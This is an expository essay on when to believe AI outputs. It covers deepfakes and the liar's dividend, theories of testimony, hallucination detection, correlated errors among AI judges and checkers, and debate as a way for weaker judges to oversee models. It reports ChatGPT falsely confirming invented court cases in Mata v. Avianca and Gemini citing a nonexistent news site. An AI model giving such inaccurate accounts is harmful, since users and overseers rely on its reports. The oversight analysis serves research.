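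Recordings also influence what people say even if nobody plays them back. A mayor who knows that someone may have filmed a meeting has a reason to describe it truthfully. Rini calls this passive regulation. It affects far more statements than direct correction does, because people check very few of the things they hear. If convincing fakes become common, the mayor can call a real video fake, so the chance that one exists no longer gives much reason to be truthful. Listeners then have less reason to trust what people tell them, including about events that nobody filmed.

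Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that recordings were never trustworthy just because a machine made them. In his view, people can rely on them because of social norms about how to make, edit and share them. A newspaper that dismisses a photographer for altering a picture is enforcing such a norm. People have manipulated photographs since the early days of photography, yet photographs have remained useful as evidence. He accepts that deepfakes are a problem, but sees them as part of a wider problem with how societies organise the sharing of knowledge, which better technology alone won't solve.

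Habgood-Coote's reply is most convincing for recordings from a newspaper or a court, where someone can lose a job or face punishment for a fake. It is less convincing for videos that unknown bystanders post online, which are often the kind that contradict powerful people. Altering a photograph well used to take skill and time, which limited the number of fakes. If making a good fake no longer takes either, existing norms may not be enough, although signed provenance records could help bystanders show where their videos came from.

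Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. This response increased support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, and it worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but it largely failed among those who had seen a video.

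At the time of these experiments, video still limited what a politician could successfully deny, as we would expect from Rini's account. The experiments predate current video models, so they don't show whether people would still trust the video today. They also tested only a single denial, but real politicians and their allies can repeat one for weeks.

People have already tried to dismiss real recordings in court. When the family of a driver who died in a Tesla sued the company, they cited recordings of its chief executive, Elon Musk, talking about the safety of its driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for their public statements. In a tentative ruling in 2023, she ordered Musk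 to answer questions under oath about whether he had made them.

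## When it is reasonable to believe what an AI system says

When Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, the judge could turn to Musk, who could testify under oath about what he had said and be punished for lying. A chatbot can't be put under oath, and philosophers disagree about how much this matters because they disagree about why anyone is justified in believing what another person says.

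### Trust by default

Philosophers use "testimony" for everything from evidence in court to a stranger's directions. In an example from an article in The Conversation, someone tells you that it is raining. Reductionists hold that you are justified in believing this only if you have a reason to think the speaker is reliable, such as knowing that they were just outside. Anti-reductionists hold that you may believe it unless you have a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that reductionists are so called because they think other sources of knowledge, together with induction, can justify relying on testimony, while anti-reductionists think testimony is a source in its own right.

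Critics often object that reductionism's standard is too strict. Small children learn most of what they know from adults whose reliability they cannot check, and adults have checked very little of what they believe about history or medicine. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because most current users were already adults with other ways to check an answer when they started using them, and researchers have measured how often chatbots are wrong.

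The usual arguments for believing statements by default are about people. Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that we may accept an intelligible statement because intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend towards the truth. Language models weaken the link between intelligibility and truth, since a model can write an intelligible chest X-ray report without having been given an X-ray.

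Jennifer Lackey's case against default trust fits chatbots well. In her example, a man walking in a forest sees an alien drop a book. It seems to be a diary in English, with an entry about tigers eating some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. He has no reason to doubt this, but he has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use English words as we do. Lackey concludes that he isn't justified in believing it. Anti-reductionists such as Perrine (*In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*) have resisted her argument.

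In practice, reductionists and anti-reductionists would give similar advice about chatbots. Leading models often get short questions about obscure facts wrong, which gives an anti-reductionist enough reason to doubt them on such questions. A reductionist can point to their good track record on well-known facts. The two sides would disagree mainly about a user who has never heard that chatbots make things up.

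Default trust would also be safer if users could sort true answers from false ones. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, calculates how much this would help. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and the user correctly accepts or rejects 90% of its statements, the probability that an accepted statement is true is

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

If the user sorts only 55% correctly, the result is about 65%. Iizuka does not settle how well people do this with AI systems. In the persuasion experiments, participants hardly noticed which persuaders made more false claims, so the lower figure is probably more realistic for unfamiliar subjects.

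### Whether a machine can testify

Some philosophers would say that theories of testimony don't apply to chatbots at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Testimony requires a speaker who intends to inform someone or takes responsibility for the truth of what they say.
2. AI systems do neither.
3. Therefore, what AI systems produce is not testimony.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds that mainstream theories include these requirements and also require the speaker to be someone we can trust. Trust here means more than reliance. In an example from The Conversation's article, a friend who lets your tulips die while you are away and an automatic sprinkler that fails both disappoint you, but only the friend can betray you. On the assurance theory of testimony, a speaker gives the listener a kind of guarantee, which ChatGPT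 cannot do.

Even if the argument is sound, it can still be reasonable to believe a machine. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who learns a machine is speaking can have good grounds for believing the announcement. The passenger relies on the railway's information system instead of a speaker's word.

In Lackey's best-known example, a schoolteacher named Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good textbooks because she considers that her duty. Her pupils learn that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Lackey argues that a speaker's words need to be reliable but the speaker doesn't need to believe them, so a chatbot without beliefs might meet this requirement.

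But Stella intends to inform her pupils, and her school can hold her responsible for what she teaches. The example shows at most that a speaker need not believe what they say, so it does not refute either requirement in the argument.

Some philosophers explain the knowledge of Stella's pupils another way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. They hold that someone at the start of the chain must have known the fact first-hand, as the biologists behind Stella's textbooks presumably did. Knowledgeable people wrote much of a chatbot's training text too. But unlike Stella, who repeats what her textbooks say, a model can combine many texts into a statement that none of their writers made. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model's origin in human testimony supports belief only if the model still responds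 to corrections about the facts after training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than they preserve who said something or what later cast doubt on it.

Under Lackey's definition, words can count as testimony if a listener reasonably takes them as conveying information, even if the speaker didn't intend to inform anyone. Sylvia Plath may not have meant anyone to read her diaries, for example, but readers of the published version can learn about her life from them. A chatbot's answer might qualify on the same basis, but Lackey also limits testimony to persons, which excludes chatbots by definition. Freiman objects that theories like this don't explain how people learn from chatbots.

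Freiman agrees that chatbots lack intentions and can't take responsibility, and assigns both to the people and institutions behind them. When we trust a bridge, we are trusting the people who built and maintain it. This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot because many people influence its answers. The company may also decline to guarantee those answers. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times", and few people would trust a bridge if its builders gave a similar warning.

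Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge this way if an AI generates a statement without another person's direct involvement, the person experiences it much like a human statement, and it is true. The definition doesn't require reliability, so if DeepSeek-V3 had happened to guess Adam Kalai's birthday correctly, the guess would count as a source of knowledge, which seems wrong.

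*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people accept chatbots' statements about facts as testimony but dismiss their statements about their own inner states. Šekrst (2026) proposes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a self-report is evidence only if it refers to the state it describes and that state helped cause it, which might justify treating the two kinds of statement differently. Šekrst found that the standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text that models first learn from but common in the example dialogues used later in training. If those dialogues are enough to produce the denial whether or not it is true, the denial is weak evidence about whether the model is conscious.

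### Reading a chatbot like an instrument

If a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, it might be more like a thermometer reading. Iizuka describes Ernest Sosa's theory that we are justified in believing an instrument if it is reliable in the situation and we have a good reason to assume so. For example, we might have seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it does.

Iizuka would replace reliability with stability, because a user can correct for a constant error, as with a clock set ten minutes fast. For example, when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often used the wrong words for technical terms such as "reliabilism", and a reader who knew the pattern could correct them. Millions of people use the same chatbot, so they can discover and share such patterns.

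The main objection is that a good instrument has a known range and known errors. A thermometer's scale has limits, and its maker can state how far off its readings may be, but a chatbot accepts any question. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, adds that a single reliability figure would mean little, because accuracy depends on the product, the topic, the wording and the earlier conversation, and developers can change the product at any time. Many errors also have no pattern that users could correct for. For example, DeepSeek-V3's wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday gave no clue to the right date.

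An approximate reading from a clock is also usually good enough, whereas a chatbot's claim that a court case exists is either right or wrong. The instrument view therefore justifies relying on a chatbot only for the kinds of questions on which someone has measured its errors, and only while the chatbot stays much the same.

### Cues that work for people and reference works

Most users have no such measurements, so they fall back on the cues they use with other sources. Magnus examines five and argues that they fail for chatbots:

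| Cue | Why it usually helps | Why Magnus thinks it fails for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources tend to know their subject | A chatbot has a model of language, not of the subject |
| Expert style | People usually learn a subject while learning to write about it | A model can learn the style without the subject |
| Plausible content | A plausible, sincere statement may be enough when little is at stake | A chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions |
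| Correct answers on what the user already knows | A source's knowledge is unlikely to stop exactly where the user's does | Accuracy on one topic says little about the next |
| Agreement between sources | Different sources can correct each other | Asking chatbots repeatedly adds little |

A user can still reject an answer that is obviously wrong. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of philosophy papers use, it once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that this is wrong. But checking an AI system on familiar material can mislead. ChatGPT could explain a well-known related argument quite well and then give a false account of the thesis. A user who had tested it on the well-known argument would have trusted the false account.

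Magnus's examples are from 2023, and his conclusions about authority and agreement now look too strong. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it represented the board internally. Magnus replies that this model learned only from games, while a chatbot also learns from other writing, including discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*. But he thereby concedes that a model can learn about a game from text, and the step representing Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that general models can also represent some of their subjects.

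Asking the same chatbot again can also help. Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers when it answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Repetition exposes guesses that change between attempts, but not mistakes the model has learned and repeats. A different AI system is more likely to catch those mistakes if its errors are independent of the first system's.

Magnus compares chatbots with Wikipedia, which raised similar worries twenty years ago. He points out that Wikipedia changed its policies to make misinformation harder to add, so people did not simply lower their standards. He doubts that chatbot developers could make similar improvements, or would want to. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, which helps if users read those pages.

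### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that language models are indifferent to whether their output is true. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter may say something true but doesn't care whether it is, whereas a liar has to consider what is true in order to hide it.

Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, adds that a bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing. Trying to deceive requires an intention, and Hicks and colleagues repeat in a published *Correction* (2024) that they are not confident chatbots have any. Their weaker claim, that models produce text without any concern for its truth, is more secure.

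Even if a chatbot is indifferent to the truth, that doesn't make its answers unreliable. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people reasonably believe it because its readings depend on the temperature. Indifference would be a reason to disbelieve a model if it meant that the model's output did not vary with the truth. We would then expect the model to be no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and we would not expect its activations to distinguish true statements from false ones.

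The evidence is against both predictions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on models' activations. It distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained far more often on questions that called for abstention than on those it should have answered. Its abstentions must have depended on some difference between the two groups, which may partly have been the wording of the questions.

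This doesn't show that models reliably use such information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's could fail on simple variations, such as negated statements, so they may detect something that only accompanies truth in the test material. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, review research in which models were overconfident and often misjudged the limits of their knowledge. They also describe models' pursuit of accuracy as largely instrumental, as when a model checks a citation because training rewarded accurate citations. A user who wants a correct citation needs the check to work well, whatever the model's reason for doing it.

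Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They argue that this harm persists even when the answer is accurate. A search engine lists documents for readers to compare, while a chatbot combines them into one answer that can hide disagreements between them. They also claim that language models cannot monitor their uncertainty and must always produce an answer. The results on abstention count against this, at least as a description of how current models behave.

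Epistemia concerns how people form beliefs more than whether the beliefs are true. Nobody can evaluate everything. A patient who hasn't studied the clinical trials still has a reason to trust a pharmacist's training, and a chatbot user may likewise have a reason to trust the chatbot's record on a certain kind of question. The concern is more serious where informed people disagree, such as over whether a town should build a new road, because an answer that hides the disagreement leaves out part of what the user needs to know.

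### Conditions proposed in 2026

Marchal and colleagues at Google propose three conditions for trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge. It must have shown that it is competent in the subject and can keep up as facts change. Its claims must be falsifiable, meaning that it presents its evidence and reasoning in a way that lets others show when it is wrong. It must behave as an honest and careful person would, for instance by admitting what it doesn't know and revising its claims when the evidence changes.

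Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, presuppose accuracy and add three conditions for high-stakes professional work:

- Humility: the system shows when an answer is uncertain or outside its competence, and what the user should do about it.
- Access: the user can inspect the evidence for an answer and challenge it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or questions because of who they are.

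All three are necessary, so doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. A warning with the first answer would not have been enough if ChatGPT had dropped it when the lawyer asked for confirmation.

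Citations alone do not give readers access to the evidence for an AI system's claim. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which three legal research tools that link answers to sources hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer has to read the case to catch this error, whereas a search would expose an invented case.

The evidence cited for epistemic injustice is a medical benchmark called IatroBench. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same clinical problem received only a general referral. This unfair treatment of the patient is a good reason to criticise the system, but a weaker reason for the psychiatrist to doubt the guidance. The psychiatrist could still be justified in believing it if it was accurate and checkable. The epistemic injustice condition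 seems to concern whether a system serves all its users properly more than whether a particular user should believe a particular answer.

### One chatbot and three questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, whether two medicines are safe together, and how the town council voted yesterday.

A user who is told that Australia's capital is Canberra can reasonably believe it without checking. Models rarely get capitals wrong, and a mistake would usually do little harm. The answer needs no warning or source, and the conditions for high-stakes work would be too strict. The user should be more careful if a country has just moved its capital, because most of the model's training text would still name the old one.

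The question about medicines is harder because the answer may be less reliable and a mistake could be serious. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pairs of medicines people ask about are dangerous. The chatbot warns about 90 of these and misses 10. It also gives a false warning about 90 of the 900 safe pairs and clears the other 810. Its warnings are then right half the time, while its reassurances are right in 810 of 820 cases, or about 98.8%.

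The user should still take the warning seriously and be wary of the reassurance, because acting on a false warning may lead only to an unneeded call to a pharmacist, while believing a false reassurance could lead to internal bleeding. At a 1.2% risk, the call is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 82 times as bad as the trouble of calling.

These rates are invented, and a real user is unlikely to know the rates for their own medicines. A correct warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, a well-known dangerous pair, is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles a rare one. The answer may also depend on the dose, the patient's kidneys or a third medicine, so a chatbot that meets the humility condition would ask about these or say they could change its answer. If it only says to consult a doctor, the user should not conclude that the pair is dangerous, since it may give patients that reply whatever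 they ask.

The chatbot's record on capitals is irrelevant to whether it is right about yesterday's council vote. Its training ended before the vote, so without a search its answer cannot depend on what the council decided. If it searches and links to a report in the local newspaper, the user can read the report and check that it concerns the right town and meeting. The user is then relying on the reporter, who is accountable for the report, and the chatbot has only helped to find it. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot should say so, and the user should treat any more specific answer as a guess. An empty search is only weak evidence that the council did not vote, because many small towns have no newspaper and the council may not publish its minutes for weeks.

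## Whether other AI systems can serve as independent checks

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about two medicines can ask a second chatbot, but the second chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. Developers have this problem on a larger scale because they use language models to grade, fact-check and supervise other models.

### What independence is worth

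Two checkers' errors are independent if knowing that one missed a false claim doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. The probability that both miss it is then the product of their miss rates.

Suppose three checkers each miss a false claim 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a cause all three share, such as an error in a reference work they all learned from. That cause alone makes all three miss 10% of false claims. If their other misses are independent, all three miss about 10.1% of false claims, nearly 13 times the figure for fully independent checkers.

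The table shows how probable a claim becomes if every checker accepts it, assuming the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand and the checkers never reject a true claim.

| Checkers that accept the claim | Probability of truth, independent misses | Probability of truth, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.9% |

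With a shared cause, the third checker adds less than one percentage point, and more checkers cannot raise the probability above 90.9%.

Language models can share errors for several reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, including its misconceptions. Two chatbots that search for a breaking story may open the same mistaken article. Similar training methods can give models similar habits, such as guessing when unsure. A model that reads another's answer before giving its own may go along with it. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even checkers with nothing else in common can make the same errors.

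A checker's miss rate depends on where the false claims come from. A model might catch 80% of the false claims that people made up for a test but far fewer of those that a similar model makes, because similar models often rate the same false claims as plausible.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

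Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A second opinion from a rival developer's model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

Random choice is a low standard for judging how often models share wrong answers, because test writers choose wrong options that look right. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter standard in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' responses to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average across ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted.

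They also looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much each pair's responses shared the same patterns. After they corrected for which characters the texts contained, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones (0.086 compared with 0.167, where 0 is the expected level and 1 the maximum). Differences in the responses' meaning had almost no relationship with this excess agreement. These findings are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether panels of dissimilar models make better checkers.

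*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) finds a similar trend among copies of a single model. When three copies of a Claude model each tried to infer a teammate's state of mind, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The part of this excess specific to the model was larger for more accurate models, ranging from nothing for Claude Haiku to a factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5.

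One possible reason that better models have more of their errors in common is that better training removes careless errors first, leaving questions on which the available text misleads every model. Better models can still make better checkers, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, and half of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, while the rest are independent. Both will then miss the same false claim about 11% of the time. If each misses only 5%, that figure falls to about 4%, even when 80% of their misses have a common cause.

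A majority vote among AI models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying the best one required knowing the correct answers.

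*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors are also correlated, but apparently less. The paper gives their usual range as 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from other studies with different questions.

When models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These were exceptions, and the key was right for most of the questions that every model got wrong.

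### Asking the same model several times

A model that guesses will often give a different answer when someone asks again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They had a model answer each question ten times. Another program then grouped answers with the same meaning by checking whether each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" went into one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, a simple version of the score is

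semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × log₂ p.

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0 bits. If five have one meaning and five another, the score is 1 bit, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3 bits. When the score is high, the model is probably guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 69% for a version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning. Semantic entropy can give false alarms. In one case, the method counted a model's answers as different because some gave the full date of a product launch and others gave only the year.

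Comparing a model's repeated answers cannot detect a falsehood that the model states every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations on a set of general-knowledge questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that other kinds of detector, including ones that don't compare repeated answers, also miss such errors.

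*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how serious this can be on hard questions. Students on a graduate course had GPT-4.1 answer each multiple-choice science question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but such high agreement raised the chance that the most common answer was right only from 48% to 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often, and their agreement was a better guide to whether they were right. These models date from 2025, and the questions were much harder than most that people ask.

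A current method improves on comparing a model's answers with each other by also comparing them with other models' answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) replaced ten answers from one small model with two from each of five models by different developers. When a model's own answers agreed closely, the other models differed from it more if it was wrong than if it was right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding the comparison with other models increased the chance that a wrong answer from GPT-4o would be scored as more doubtful than a right one, from 59% to 70%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance rose only from 53% to 58%.

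The method still misses errors that all the models share. It also works less well for summaries and other tasks with many good answers, where models can differ without any being wrong.

### Having a second model grade the first

A grading model usually receives a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. For a longer text, a fact-checking program splits it into separate claims, and the grader judges each one from memory or from documents it has opened. Unlike repeated sampling, a separate grader can catch an error that the model that wrote the answer makes every time, provided the grader doesn't make it too.

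Kim and colleagues tested a simple form of grading that used one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Suppose an AI judge checks another model's answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 questions and the model on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge accepts 64 answers and puts the model's accuracy at 64%. The judge is still useful, because it catches the other 31 of the model's 40 wrong answers. But asking the same judge again won't catch the 9 it accepted, because it makes the same errors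 itself.

In real use, a grader also reads the other model's explanation and may accept a false claim from it. The grader can avoid this by solving the problem without seeing the first answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 competition mathematics problems. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem. When a model scored these solutions, its choice was right on 30% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 37%. When four models from different developers each solved the problems separately, their majority answer was right on 57%, which is as high as any method of choosing among the 12 solutions could reach.

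The advantage nearly disappeared on graduate-level science questions, where the panel scored 36% and choosing the most common answer scored 33%. Models that share a scientific misconception give the same wrong answer, while wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ from one another. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and on none of the mathematics problems. The mathematics result comes from only 30 problems, and the scores look low for the models Liu used, so the size of the gains may not hold in other settings.

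A second model can also help detect errors without writing an assessment of the answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are according to a second model. This works best when the first model is confidently wrong and the second assigns a low probability to its mistake. It fails when both models have learned the same mistake, because the second model then doesn't assign it a low probability.

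### Having two models argue before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The idea is that each debater has a reason to point out flaws that the judge would not find alone. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate between AI systems on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words, and the judge then chose a statement. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

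The accuracy of human judges rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but did not improve when a single model argued for an answer that might be true or false. Even 58% is a weak check, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain, of 6.9 percentage points, when people judged claims about COVID-19, and again no gain from a single adviser.

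AI judges had mixed results in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. For example, if a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through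 that input itself. This suggests when a critic helps an AI judge, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore get much of the gain from one critique, without running a full debate.

Debate can expose a falsehood if one debater points to something the judge can check. It helps little if neither debater knows the relevant fact, which is more likely when both are copies of the same model. If both assigned answers are false, the judge will choose a false one whatever the debaters say.

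### When checkers read each other's answers

Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss a debate before giving their final verdicts. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the group had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were correct changed their answer more often than those who were mistaken, although the correct ones had reported more confidence.

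Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of seven that mixed models from different developers, but groups of seven copies of one model did no better after discussion. Human judges also gained nothing from discussing a debate with each other, but a vote weighted by their confidence was right 65% of the time.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims when they exchange messages, largely regardless of which models are connected. The largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently. Still, someone who wants several opinions should collect them before any model sees another's answer, because models that agree afterward may be repeating one model's opinion.

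### What AI checkers can contribute

The main advantage of AI checkers is that they can check far more than people can. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model rated 466,769 claims. One person working full time would need about 19 years to check that many at five minutes each. Even a checker that shares half its errors with the system it checks can find many mistakes that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

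Outside documents can add information that neither model has in memory. Elasky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate helped the judge more than a single adviser did, but this advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Some of the benefit seems to have come from the evidence that debaters brought to the judge rather than from their arguments. A model can still misread a document, and two models that read the same document can both repeat its errors.

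Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement. If two chatbots give opposite answers about whether a pair of medicines is safe to take together, at least one is wrong, however similar the systems are, and the user knows to ask a pharmacist. If the chatbots agree, both may have learned the same mistake.

Agreement between checkers is stronger evidence the more their sources and methods differ, and even a little overlap weakens it. If just a tenth of the misses by the three checkers described earlier have a common cause, 2.6% of false claims get past all three, more than three times the 0.8% for independent checkers. When two chatbots both say from memory that the medicines are safe, the second adds little evidence. A system that reads the manufacturer's current leaflet adds more, because an old error in the training text would not change what the leaflet says. Another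 system that consults a hospital's database of drug interactions adds still more, unless the hospital copied its entry from the leaflet.

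## Testing claims against sources, proofs, experiments and recordings

A manufacturer's leaflet is a good check on a claim about medicines, but other kinds of claim need other checks:

| Claim | Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source supports this | Find the source and read it | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| This theorem is true | Have a computer check a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what the prose claims |
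| This program works | Run it on chosen inputs | It is right on those inputs | Every other input |
| Nature behaves this way | Predict a result, run the experiment, have others repeat it | The prediction held | Whether a different explanation predicts the same result |
| This recording shows a real event | Look for a signed record or a watermark | Who signed the file, or which tool made it | Whether the scene was what it seems |

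### Sources

To check a citation, the reader finds out whether the source exists, reads the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim, and then asks how the source's writer knew.

Jean-Hugues Roy, who teaches journalism at the University of Quebec at Montreal, tested seven leading chatbots as news sources by questioning them every day in September 2025. Wilkins reports on the test for the technology site Futurism, and Roy describes it in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. Only 37% of the 839 responses gave a complete, working web address for a source, and only 47% of the summaries were accurate.

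Gemini once cited a nonexistent news site, fake-example.ca, for a story that school bus drivers in Quebec had gone on strike on 12 September. School transport was disrupted that day, but the cause was a technical problem with one manufacturer's buses. A parent whose child's bus had not come might well have believed the story, but trying the address would have shown that the site did not exist.

A dead link does not prove that a story is false, because websites move their pages and a chatbot can garble the address of a real article. The reader has to look for the story elsewhere before relying on it.

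Courts have begun to require lawyers to take the first two steps. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an American court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

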